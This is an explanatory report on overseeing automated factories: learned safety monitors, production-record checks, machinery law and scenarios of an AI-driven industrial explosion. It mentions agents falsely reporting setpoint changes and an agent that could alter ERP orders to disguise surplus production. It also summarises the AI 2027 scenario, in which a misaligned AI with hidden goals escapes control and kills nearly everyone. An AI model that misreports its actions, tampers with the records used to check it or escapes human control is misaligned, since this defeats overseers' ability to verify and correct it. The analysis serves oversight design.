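| Rule | Extra production time | Motors made in the time that 100 would take without stops |
|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor, fixed zones | 9% | 92 |
| Learned monitor, stop zones that grow with the robot's speed | 11% | 90 |
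| Stop for anything within 0.2 m of the table | 23% | 81 |

The growing zones combine learned and fixed checks. A network finds the obstacles, and a formula like the one for placing a light curtain sets the distance at which the robot must stop.

The simple distance rule caused more than twice as much delay as the learned monitor, but the comparison somewhat favors the learned monitor because it could slow the robot down, whereas the distance rule could only stop it. A distance rule with a slow-down zone might do better than 23%. Ten motors are also a small sample, and workers in a recording cannot react to the robot, so the replay misses any change in how they would have moved.

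A monitor can also save time by overlooking people, so the 9% should be reported with a missed-detection rate. After training in simulation alone, the network detected obstacles where there were none. The team corrected this with less than eight minutes of scans of the real cell without people in it, all labelled empty. The training therefore included no real scans of a person, and people were represented only by simulated boxes. The network repeatedly slowed or stopped the robot as workers approached, which is reassuring, but a few hours of this cannot show how often it would miss someone.

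Kim and colleagues also calculated how hard the robot could hit a person in the slow-down zone. The peak energy was 0.295 joules, below the limits they used for a hand (0.49) and a chest (1.60) but above the limit for a face (0.11). The arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, so a blow to the face is unlikely. The robot runs at 70% of normal speed in this zone, and energy rises with the square of speed, so at full speed the same arm would carry about 0.60 joules, more than the limit for a hand. The impact therefore stays below the hand limit only if the network has detected the person and slowed the robot. Otherwise the person depends on the robot's built-in collision stop.

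### Hazards that the check does not cover

A runtime check enforces only the conditions that someone wrote down. The cart's filter prevents it from hitting an obstacle ahead, but braking at 2 m/s² might throw a loose stack of blanks onto a person in front of it. The engineers could add a second condition that limits braking to 1 m/s² when the cart is loaded. The highest safe speed with 0.5 m of free distance would then be 1.0 m/s.

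Suppose someone steps out half a metre ahead of a loaded cart that is moving at 1.3 m/s. The cart has to brake at about 1.7 m/s² to avoid the person, but it can't exceed 1 m/s² without losing its load. No command satisfies both conditions, so the optimisation problem has no solution, and the engineers have to decide beforehand which condition to relax. If the person steps out only 0.3 m ahead, even full braking is too weak. A barrier function can keep a machine safe only if it starts from a state in which a collision is still avoidable.

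The check also needs something safe to switch to. The cart can brake, but the humanoid still has to balance after it stops, using the same motors and computer it uses for ordinary work. Sun and colleagues suggest adding another controller that, when the robot cannot stop safely, would first steer it back to a state where it can. That controller would also need testing. In the water tank, the safe choice depends on the water level, and a plant with many connected tanks may have no single setting that is safe for all of them.

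## Checking that what was made was ordered

Safety functions and runtime checks won't catch brackets that nobody ordered, so someone has to compare what the cell made with what customers ordered. Factories already keep most of the records needed for this, mainly for billing and maintenance. Nobody seems to have measured how well such comparisons catch unordered production, so we have to infer their value from where each record comes from.

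### Five records of one night

Suppose a cell has an order for 400 brackets but makes 440 in one night, taking 90 seconds to cut each one from its own blank.

| Record | Source of the figure | If the cell makes 400 | If the cell makes 440 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work order | Customer's order in the ERP system | 400 parts | 400 parts |
| Part record | PLC's count, stored by the MES | 400 parts | 440 parts |
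| Machine hours | PLC's timer | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| Material use | Count of the blanks left on the rack | 400 blanks | 440 blanks |
| Energy use | Separate meter on the mill's supply | 80 kWh | 88 kWh |

If everything works, four records will not match the order. But the part record and the machine hours both come from the PLC. If its program counts parts and time only while a job is open, and the 40 extra brackets are made after the job closes, both records will still match the order.

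The material record may not be independent either. At many plants, business software subtracts one blank from stock for each bracket the PLC reports, a practice called backflushing, and nobody counts the rack every night. The part record, the hours and the stock figure then agree with the order, but all three are based on one PLC's reports.

The remaining checks are the energy meter and a physical count of the blanks. The meter's nightly total is a fairly crude check. If it varies by about 3% for ordinary reasons, such as a blunt tool, 8 extra kWh will stand out, but the 2 kWh used to make ten extra brackets will not. The time of use is more informative, because a mill that draws cutting power at four in the morning, an hour after its last job ended, needs an explanation whatever the total.

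Energy data can also be very detailed. *Turning Hearsay into Discovery* (2025) describes how an industrial 3D printer's power use can reveal the design of the object it is making. The paper is about design theft, but a plant could presumably use the same signal to check that a machine made the right part. Without that check, if the cell makes 400 hinges instead of brackets from the same blanks in the same time, all five records may still match the order, and someone will have to look at a part to find the mistake.

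### The material balance

A material balance compares the material that should be in a plant with the material that is there:

gap = opening stock + receipts − shipments − scrap − closing stock

Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that look for undeclared use of uranium and plutonium, rely partly on this calculation. Inspectors call the gap "material unaccounted for". According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the regular stocktaking behind these balances is one of the main ways to detect theft or diversion.

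Suppose the bracket plant makes 12,000 brackets a month. Each blank weighs 0.5 kg, of which 0.3 kg becomes the bracket and 0.2 kg becomes chips. The last column of the table gives the typical error of each weighing.

| Entry | Aluminium | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000 kg | 10 kg |
| Receipts | 6,000 kg | 4 kg |
| Brackets shipped | 3,600 kg | 3 kg |
| Chips and scrap | 2,370 kg | 20 kg |
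| Closing stock | 2,000 kg | 10 kg |
| Gap | 30 kg | 25 kg |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the typical combined error is √(10² + 4² + 3² + 20² + 10²) = 25 kg. Most of this comes from the chips, which are hard to weigh accurately because they are wet with coolant. If the plant investigates any monthly gap above 75 kg, three times the typical error, measurement error alone will trigger an investigation only about once in 60 years. The 30 kg gap is well below this threshold and is unremarkable.

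If someone takes 400 finished brackets, the chips stay in the bin and 120 kg goes missing. The gap will then exceed the 75 kg limit about 96% of the time. If someone takes 83 brackets a month, or fewer than three a night, the monthly loss is 25 kg, and each month's balance has only about a 2% chance of exceeding the limit. Over a year, in which about 1,000 brackets would be taken, the chance that any month exceeds it is about one in four.

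Adding the months together works better. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so the stock counts in between cancel out. The error for the whole year is √(10² + 10² + 12 × (4² + 3² + 20²)), or about 73 kg. The investigation limit rises to about 218 kg, but the average gap rises to 300 kg, so the yearly balance detects the loss almost nine times in ten.

This works only if the errors are random. A chip scale that always reads 1% low produces a gap of about 24 kg every month, which looks just like the theft. A yearly test may also come too late to help. The NRC describes stocktaking as a complement to faster methods such as process monitoring.

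Losses are harder to detect in larger plants. In a plant with ten times the throughput and the same percentage errors, the monthly limit would be 750 kg, and a loss of 120 kg would fall well below it. Nuclear inspectors have met the same difficulty. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center cites a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of MIT argued that political and technical obstacles prevented the International Atomic Energy Agency from meeting its detection goals at large plants that process plutonium in bulk.

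Counting avoids much of this error. According to a US Department of Energy glossary, the gap should be zero where a site handles separate items, and any other result needs investigation. Some gap is normal for bulk material. The bracket plant can count its blanks and brackets, so it would notice in the first month that 83 were missing. A plant that prints parts from metal powder has to rely on weighing.

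A material balance also detects only material that has left the plant. If the 40 unordered brackets are sitting in the warehouse, they count as closing stock and the gap is zero. To find them, the plant has to count each type of part separately and compare the counts with the orders.

### Small batches and learned scheduling

Comparing output with orders is easiest in a plant that does the same thing every night. If a robot cell makes 30 batches of 400 brackets a month, the planner will probably notice a batch of hinges. If a learned scheduler splits the same work into 1,200 batches of ten and reorders them as conditions change, nobody knows from memory what should be running at two in the morning.

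Small batches also make a large surplus normal. Plants often make spares in case some parts fail inspection. For a plant making 12,000 brackets a month, four spares in each batch of 400 come to 120, but one spare in each batch of ten comes to 1,200. Unordered parts can easily go unnoticed in a surplus of that size.

Reviewing every unfamiliar job by hand soon becomes impractical. If 300 of the 1,200 batches are for parts the plant has never made before, and each takes five minutes to look up, the review takes 25 hours a month. An anomaly detector would not help much either, since most of its alarms would be false.

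Automated records can make the task easier than it was on paper. Software can check in seconds that every batch matches an order, that the quantities agree, and that no order has two batches where it needs one, so the planner sees only the exceptions. For this to work, the scheduler must not be able to write the record it is checked against. An AI agent that can change orders in the ERP system could make surplus batches look ordered, so the software should compare each batch with the customer's own purchase order.

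### The right quantity of a defective part

A product can match the order in count and weight even when its design has been changed. *Cyber-Physical Vulnerabilities in Additive Manufacturing Systems* (2014) compared normal nylon test pieces with pieces printed from design files altered to include a hidden internal flaw. On average, the flawed pieces began to give way at 930 newtons instead of 1,085, a loss of 14%, and broke after stretching by 5.8% instead of 10.4%.

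Measuring and weighing the pieces revealed no difference. The researchers could see the flaw by holding a piece up to a light, but only because the plastic was thin (3.2 mm). They made the alteration themselves and tested only a few pieces, so the result shows that ordinary inspection can miss such a change but doesn't show how often it happens in factories.

A camera that compares each layer with the design file would not have helped, because the flaw was in the file. The researchers suggest comparing hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. If the designer's hash and the printer's hash differ, the file changed on the way. This comparison won't detect a change made before the designer calculated the hash, because the two hashes will still match.

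Other checks look for signs of interference during production. *Securing Smart Manufacturing* compares ways to detect changed designs and injected commands in the network traffic of a real computer-controlled machine tool. Such methods probably work best on repeated jobs, because the plant has no earlier traffic to compare with when it makes a part for the first time.

Researchers at Rutgers University propose using digital twins, virtual copies of the part and the process, to keep production going during an attack. According to 3Dnatives (2026), the system corrected flaws in a part's shape during tests without access to the original design file. That could save a night's production, but the plant would still need a record of each correction, even one that improved the product, because otherwise no one would know the software had made a change.

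### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Some machine makers try to prevent unauthorised production by controlling where a machine can run. Precise machine tools can make parts for weapons and uranium centrifuges, so governments require licences to export the best ones. In 2008 Japanese authorities raided the manufacturer Horkos, which they suspected of declaring such machines as less capable models to avoid the licence requirement, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Japnese Bust Export Violator* (2008).

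A licence covers the first sale, but the buyer may later sell the machine to someone else. Mazak, a Japanese maker, therefore announced that it would fit a detector to every new machine. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* explains that any move trips the detector, and the machine will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak. Komatsu offers a similar password to customers who register the machine's new owner and location, according to its *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines*. DMG MORI says it equips all its machines with GPS-based devices, partly to prevent military use after a customer goes bankrupt.

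The practice is common enough in Japan that the industry has a standard notice about it. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that the system stops a machine if it is moved or vibrates above a set level. A forklift that bumps the mill at night could presumably stop production until someone calls the maker.

The lock ensures that a person at the maker learns of a move before the machine works again. But the bracket cell could mill centrifuge parts at its registered address for years without triggering the lock.

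### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

Two US states have passed laws that may eventually require machines to check what they are about to make. The laws target "ghost guns", homemade firearms without serial numbers. *'It's not going to work'* (Lieb, 2026) reports that US authorities received reports of about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These figures don't show how many of the guns were made with 3D printers.

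Under both laws, the printer would compare each design file with known firearm designs and block any match. New York enacted its law in May 2026, and California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September. Neither state yet requires any printer to have the technology. The table uses the New York text from the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) and *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), and two accounts of the California law, CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) and *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026).

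| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Machines that add or remove material according to a digital file | Printers that build objects in layers of "a resin or similar material" |
| First condition | A working group does not find blocking infeasible | The standards body ASTM International publishes a standard, and the state accepts that it shows blocking is feasible |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state issues guidance, which may take up to two years |
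| How the ban could fail to start | The working group reports that blocking is infeasible | ASTM publishes no standard by 1 July 2029, after which the state no longer has to check |
| Exemptions | Licensed gunsmiths who also hold a federal firearms licence, with the attorney general's authorisation | Printers used only to make props for entertainment, and others the state may add |

New York's deadlines add up to about three years, so the ban is unlikely to start before 2029. The law's definition is unusually broad and appears to cover the mill in the bracket cell, because a computer-controlled mill removes material according to a digital file. California's definition would exclude the mill but might include industrial printers, because legislators dropped an exemption for machines sold only to industries such as aerospace and carmaking.

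Colorado's new law applies to people who knowingly print working guns or gun parts and does not regulate the printer, as Thubron explains in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*. A Washington State bill, like California's, proposed blocking software, according to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers* (2026).

Supporters point out that software for comparing shapes already exists, and an employee of Physna, which develops it, told Lieb that the method is mature and ready for this use. But recognising a deliberately altered shape is harder than recognising one in a catalogue. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports the laws but expects them to fail because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, adds that people can build a printer from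 widely available equipment.

A stricter filter would catch more altered designs but also block more harmless ones. EFF's Rory Mir told Lieb that an ordinary pipe may resemble a gun part, and an S-shaped wall hook may resemble a device that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The world has over 3 million 3D printers. If each ran one job a day and the filter wrongly blocked one job in 1,000, it would stop about 3,000 harmless jobs daily. Critics also worry that sending designs to a cloud service for checking could compromise privacy, and that owners might not be able to install open-source software on their printers.

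The factory's problem is easier in one respect, because its operators know which designs they intend to make, whereas a gun filter has to recognise every forbidden design, including new ones. The operators could let a machine run only files whose hashes match an approved list. This would block unknown gun parts as reliably as known ones, but it would not have stopped Bambu Lab's printers from repeating jobs their owners had already approved. To prevent that, the machine would also have to check that the order was still open and how many parts it had already made.

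## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Laws on 3D printers that block the printing of guns are unusual, because most law on factory machines deals with injuries rather than what the machines make. Laws are binding, technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and official guidance is advice.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is the most detailed law on learned controllers. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Dealers may keep selling machines that reached the market under the old directive, so for years most robots in European factories will predate the new rules. A plant that builds a cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the regulation would cover a cell like Neuromeka's motor cell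 if the company built one in Europe after that date.

### Assessment before sale

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, meet the regulation's essential safety requirements, prepare technical documentation and attach the CE mark. The machine's category determines whether anyone else examines it.

| Category | Who assesses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the regulation's list | The manufacturer | A robot cell whose learned controller only handles parts |
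| Part B of the list | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body | A light curtain or a safety PLC |
| Part A of the list | Always a notified body | A safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess machinery. It can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check a finished machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that always need such an assessment. Two cover safety systems that use machine learning, and the others include vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools.

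The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a website about industry standards, sets out a broad reading that covers most machine learning, because a network's behaviour evolved during training even if it never learns again. On a narrower reading, only a system that keeps learning after sale is self-evolving. A manufacturer could then avoid Part A by freezing the network before selling it.

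The choice of reading may not matter much for a learned device that detects people. A frozen device would still belong in Part B with the light curtains, and its manufacturer could assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. No harmonised standards for AI in machinery are available yet, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. A notified body would therefore probably have to examine the device under either reading. The reading matters more for learned safety software inside a machine, such as the monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can stop, because Part B might not cover such software.

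Neither reading covers a learned controller without a safety function. If a network only picks blanks from a heap, and a fence and light curtain protect people from the robot, the manufacturer does its own assessment of the cell. The European Union still requires that assessment to include hazards that may arise as the machine's behaviour evolves, if the evolution is intended and the hazards are foreseeable at the time of sale.

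### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in products that need an outside assessment. A manufacturer of an anti-collision system that uses machine learning could therefore have faced separate technical rules for AI and for machinery.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. For high-risk AI in machinery, only the AI Act's classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some closing articles still apply directly, not its detailed duties such as risk management and human oversight. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must also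 reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only optimises performance, automates work or checks quality does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The optimiser that lowers the clamp pressure in the bracket cell is a safety component if the mill could throw a loose bracket at someone, but not if the bracket would only come out crooked. The manufacturer has to work out which is true, and the answer may change if the plant later removes a guard.

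The European Union justified the changes partly by citing the risk of overlapping rules, inconsistent interpretations and uneven enforcement. It also acknowledged that delays in standards and in national authorities' preparations had made compliance harder than expected. The argument about overlap is convincing for duplicate assessments, because documenting the same anti-collision system twice costs money and may not make anyone safer.

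There is also a good case for stricter rules. The Siemens researchers judged their humanoid monitor by the SIL 2 limit for rarely used functions, which an outside assessor would have had a fair chance of noticing. Learned controllers that handle parts need no outside assessment, although they can also cause accidents, for instance when a technician is inside the fence.

From January 2027 to August 2028, manufacturers of AI-equipped machines will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements but not the more detailed ones that the Commission has yet to write. The AI Act's duties for AI in other regulated products also start on 2 August 2028, so machinery is not getting special treatment. EUROGIP points out that the reform's effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Manufacturers will mainly save paperwork if the Commission copies the AI Act's duties faithfully, but critics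 of the change will have been right if it weakens those duties.

The European Commission can also tighten the rules without a new law. It must put a category of machines in Part A if they pose a serious risk and, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing the risk are uncertain. Humanoid robots might qualify on both grounds. But the Commission must also weigh accident data from at least the previous four years, and existing records contain almost nothing about learned controllers.

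### Robot standards and AI in safety functions

Following a standard is usually the easiest way to meet a legal requirement. In the EU, the authorities presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method but then has to show that it works.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main standard for industrial robots and the cells around them. The US robotics association A3 has published an American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Both are voluntary, although customers often make compliance a condition of purchase. Ding and colleagues explain that ISO 10218 does not suit humanoids because it assumes a robot is safe once it has stopped or lost power. An ISO group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues still found no dedicated safety standard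 for industrial humanoids.

Standards for safety software have little room for learning. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI as a way of correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more open to AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and ways to verify them.
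- Class III: engineers do not yet know how to do that.

A small network with a few well-understood inputs might be in Class I or II, but a model that turns camera images into robot movements would be hard to place above Class III if it had to protect people by itself. The report also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that other safeguards keep separate from that function. A fixed runtime check can move a learned controller into the second group, where its failures matter less.

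TR 5469 contains no requirements, so manufacturers cannot comply with it as they do with IEC 61508. ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up, TS 22440, which is meant to include some. A technical specification is also voluntary, but it would give assessors requirements to check against. CISA warned in December 2025 that international AI standards mostly suited office IT, and that AI systems might not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

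### Supervision during operation

Factory owners often rely on someone to watch the machines. In its Machinery Regulation, the European Union tells manufacturers to design machines in a way that avoids "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The rule fits the experiments in which people missed more signals after half an hour, but it does not require anyone to be watching.

Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to show operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. A robot can fairly easily display its next target before it moves. Explaining why is harder, because the explanation may be as false as the setpoint changes that Joo and Kim's agents reported.

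The strongest supervision duty applies to machines that drive themselves, such as the cart that brings blanks to the bracket cell. Where relevant, the regulation's chapter on mobile machinery requires a supervisory function that gives a person at a distance a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and where it is moving. The function must also warn that person when a situation needs intervention. The machine may not operate unless this function is active.

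This duty is binding and still applies when a manufacturer updates the cart's software, but it covers the cart and not the mill. The supervisor would know that the cart had carried 440 blanks safely to the cell, but might not know that the order was for 400.

### Records and changes after sale

The EU Machinery Regulation sets two logging requirements for manufacturers. A machine must be able to record each new version of its safety software and each intervention in it, and these records must be kept for five years. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour, its software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety decisions, which must be kept for one year. The regulation limits the purpose of both logs to proving conformity when a national authority asks for evidence, and it doesn't require anyone at the plant to read them.

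Another rule would help with unannounced software updates from suppliers. It requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether or not the change was legitimate. An engineer could use this evidence to establish that something changed and when, but would still have to find out how the change affected the parts.

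A machine requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that calls for new protective measures, such as a guard or a protective device that involves changing the safety control system. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine.

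If the bracket plant loads a model that makes the robot move faster than the manufacturer planned, and the cell then needs an extra scanner wired into the safety PLC, the plant has made a substantial modification and must assess the cell again. A new model that only causes the robot to grip more blanks badly is not a substantial modification. Neither is monthly retraining that the manufacturer planned, so the original assessment should cover its risks.

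Nobody can fully predict what a future version of a learned controller will do. The regulation partly addresses this by limiting the control system. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. Engineers can enforce the limits on space with fixed checks, whatever the network learns.

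### Starting and stopping

A machine may generally start only when someone deliberately operates a control. However, the European Union lets a machine in automatic mode start, restart or change its operating conditions without human intervention if this does not create a hazard. A robot cell may therefore switch itself from making brackets to making hinges overnight, as long as nobody could get hurt.

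The regulation requires every machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and the stop command must take priority over the start command. The power to the moving parts must then go off, which would make a humanoid fall over. The regulation does allow the power to stay on where operation requires it, as long as the stopped condition is monitored and maintained. Emergency stops must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, which seems to allow a robot to finish its step if it has to. Even with these exceptions, there is still no failure rate for the robot's balance.

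Where a requirement is beyond the state of the art, manufacturers have to come as close to it as they can. This keeps the law usable for new machines but leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever assesses them.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

CISA and its eight partner agencies wrote their guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and waterworks, but most of it would also suit a factory. The guidance, which is voluntary, describes ten risks.

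| Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attackers manipulate the data, the model or its software to get past safety measures |
| Data quality | Good sensor data is hard to collect, and a central store of it helps attackers plan |
| Model drift | Accuracy falls when new data differs from the training data |
| Lack of explainability | Staff struggle to diagnose errors and audit decisions |
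| Operator workload | False alarms distract operators and cause needless stops |
| Regulatory compliance | A regulator may require an audit trail that is difficult to produce |
| Dependency | Staff miss what the AI misses and lose their manual skills |
| Interoperability | The AI does not fit the plant's existing data formats and protocols |
| Complexity | Additional components make faults harder to trace |
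| Reliability | The AI makes poor decisions or invents plausible but false information |

Because of the last risk, CISA writes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. The agencies do not object to language models in business networks, where they could work on data exported from the plant.

The agencies recommend limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, because problems can escalate before operators notice. When an AI system is changing control logic, a person should be able to step in at points set by safety thresholds or by readings from an alternative sensor. For example, the optimiser in the bracket cell might have to wait for approval after lowering the clamp pressure by 2 bar.

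The agencies also prefer data to flow only outwards, from the plant to the AI system, with no permanent connection back into the control network. An intruder who takes over the AI system then cannot use it to reach the PLCs. This arrangement suits a model that predicts bearing failures and advises a maintenance planner. A learned controller that moves a valve must send commands into the control network, so the plant has to give up some of this protection.

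CISA says plants should set a threshold for switching back to conventional automation or manual control, and should include AI failures in their emergency plans. It also says buyers should negotiate the right to disable AI features and ask suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. This advice applies throughout a system's life, so it covers changes after sale better than most binding rules do. NSA (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency, which co-wrote the guidance, adds a simpler test in its summary, which is to use AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

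### Workplace rules in the United States and China

The US has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation's assessment before sale, and its law places duties mainly on employers. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots, but employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Binding rules on machine guards and lockout also apply to robots. An inspector can cite an industry standard such as R15.06 as evidence that employers knew about a hazard.

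An employer's duty lasts as long as people work near the machine, so it covers a robot whose software changes after sale. But it does not specify how to judge a learned controller. It also has little bearing on what happens at night if nobody enters the building.

China's Work Safety Law likewise binds employers, requiring them to maintain and test safety equipment. Since a 2021 amendment, it has also forbidden them to switch off alarms and monitoring equipment that directly affect safety, or to falsify its data. These rules don't cover ignoring a production report, but an operator who silences a troublesome gas alarm for the night may be breaking the law.

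China's recent policy on AI in factories mainly promotes adoption. 武 and 洪 report that the industry ministry and other departments issued an "AI + manufacturing" plan in January 2026 to speed up the use of AI. The four grades of smart factory are part of the same effort. They give companies a target, but a high grade does not certify that a factory is safe.

### Whether anyone has to know what a factory is making

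None of these general rules requires a person to know what an unattended factory is producing. A European plant could comply with the Machinery Regulation while its mill makes hinges nobody ordered, provided the mill starts safely, stays within its movement space and keeps its safety logs. The requirement to stay within a "defined task" comes closest, but that phrase presumably refers to the kind of work the machine is for, so a mill meant to cut brackets could cut 40 extra without breaching it.

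This is partly deliberate. Safety law is meant to protect people, and lawmakers have generally left waste, such as surplus brackets, to the company that bears the cost. This approach works less well when a faulty product might be dangerous after it leaves the factory, such as a weak bracket used in a lift. Product-safety and liability law may then apply, but often only after someone has found the fault.

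Medicines have stricter rules. Before a batch can be sold in the EU, a named "qualified person" must certify that the manufacturer made and checked it properly. The factory can run all night with no one there, but the tablets stay in the warehouse until that person has reviewed the batch. A plant that makes brackets has no such duty, although a lift maker that buys them could require a similar check in its contract.

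## Whether automated industry could escape human control as a whole

A bracket plant that goes wrong overnight would still stop if people no longer sold it aluminium and electricity, repaired its mill and bought its brackets. Some researchers argue that this check could disappear if AI planned production, robots built more robots and factories, and people gradually lost the knowledge or the means to intervene. No such industry exists, so the evidence consists of economic data, growth calculations and scenarios.

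### The industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the process an industrial explosion. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories reproduce themselves about once a year. That rate assumes today's physical technology but full automation of mental work. In the last stage, very small machines build things from tiny parts. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, keeps the three stages and also discusses the case for doubling every week.

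Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar scenario, with dates, in *AI 2027*. They assume that by the end of 2027 AI is far more capable than any person and has goals its makers did not intend and cannot detect. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special zones where AI plans production and most permits no longer apply. Workers follow its instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it does this after automating enough of the economy to survive without people.

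The team has since revised its dates twice. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both revisions mainly concern software, so they change when the scenario would begin but provide little evidence about how fast robots would multiply.

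*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) relies on much weaker assumptions. AI must be able to do people's mental work at a competitive price, but it need not be superhuman or invent anything. Binder took US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 and calculated how fast an economy could expand if it could also manufacture its workers. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The economy would grow this quickly mainly because it could reinvest its output, whereas people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

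### What a doubling time means

Suppose an industry can produce goods worth as much as all its own equipment in a time T, and its owners use everything to expand it. After T there is twice as much equipment, so after t years:

capacity = starting capacity × 2^(t ÷ T)

This is approximate because new machines start work before T is over, which shortens the doubling time to about 0.7T, while wear and construction delays lengthen it. The table compares several doubling times. The figure for robot arms comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI.

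| Doubling time | Example | Capacity after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Binder's estimate, with everything reinvested | 1,024 times |
| 20 months | Binder's estimate, with half reinvested | 64 times |
| 5 years | A slower case, for comparison | 4 times |
| 8 years | Output of robot arms, on the trend since 2022 | 2.4 times |
| 20 years | The human economy, according to *AI 2027* | 1.4 times |

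The doubling time T has to cover the whole supply chain, not just the robots. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. If robots doubled every six weeks, their number would grow about 400-fold in a year, but Binder estimates that the whole economy would only double in that time, because the machines robots tend, the buildings they stand in, and the supply of steel and electricity have to multiply too.

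A shortage of one part can stop robots from building more robots. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid contains six planetary gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went into humanoids. Even robots that could assemble one another in an hour could not exceed that yearly number until somebody built more gearbox factories.

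Denain and Rivière expect gearbox makers to expand. If demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. In *AI 2027*, annual production reaches 12 million robots of all kinds after a single year. Much of the gap arises because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and mostly set aside robots that build robots.

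### Where people could still stop the growth

The loop is easiest to interrupt while robots can do only part of the work. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before workers run short, because those who lose the other 19 tasks can take on the remaining one. At one doubling a year, this growth would take a little over four years, and during that time the people doing the remaining task could stop production by refusing to work. Binder expects someone to have automated the task by then. The journalist Timothy B. Lee objects that such tasks are scattered, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work needs that person on site.

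Maintenance slows growth even when robots do it. If an industry can reproduce its equipment in a year but the equipment lasts only two, half of each year's output goes to replacing what wears out, and doubling takes twice as long. If the equipment lasts only one year, the industry doesn't grow at all.

Energy would limit growth in the first few years. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Cheap oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time towards two years. Minerals are less of an obstacle, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. A grid operator could still cut power to an automated factory that did not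 yet have its own power station.

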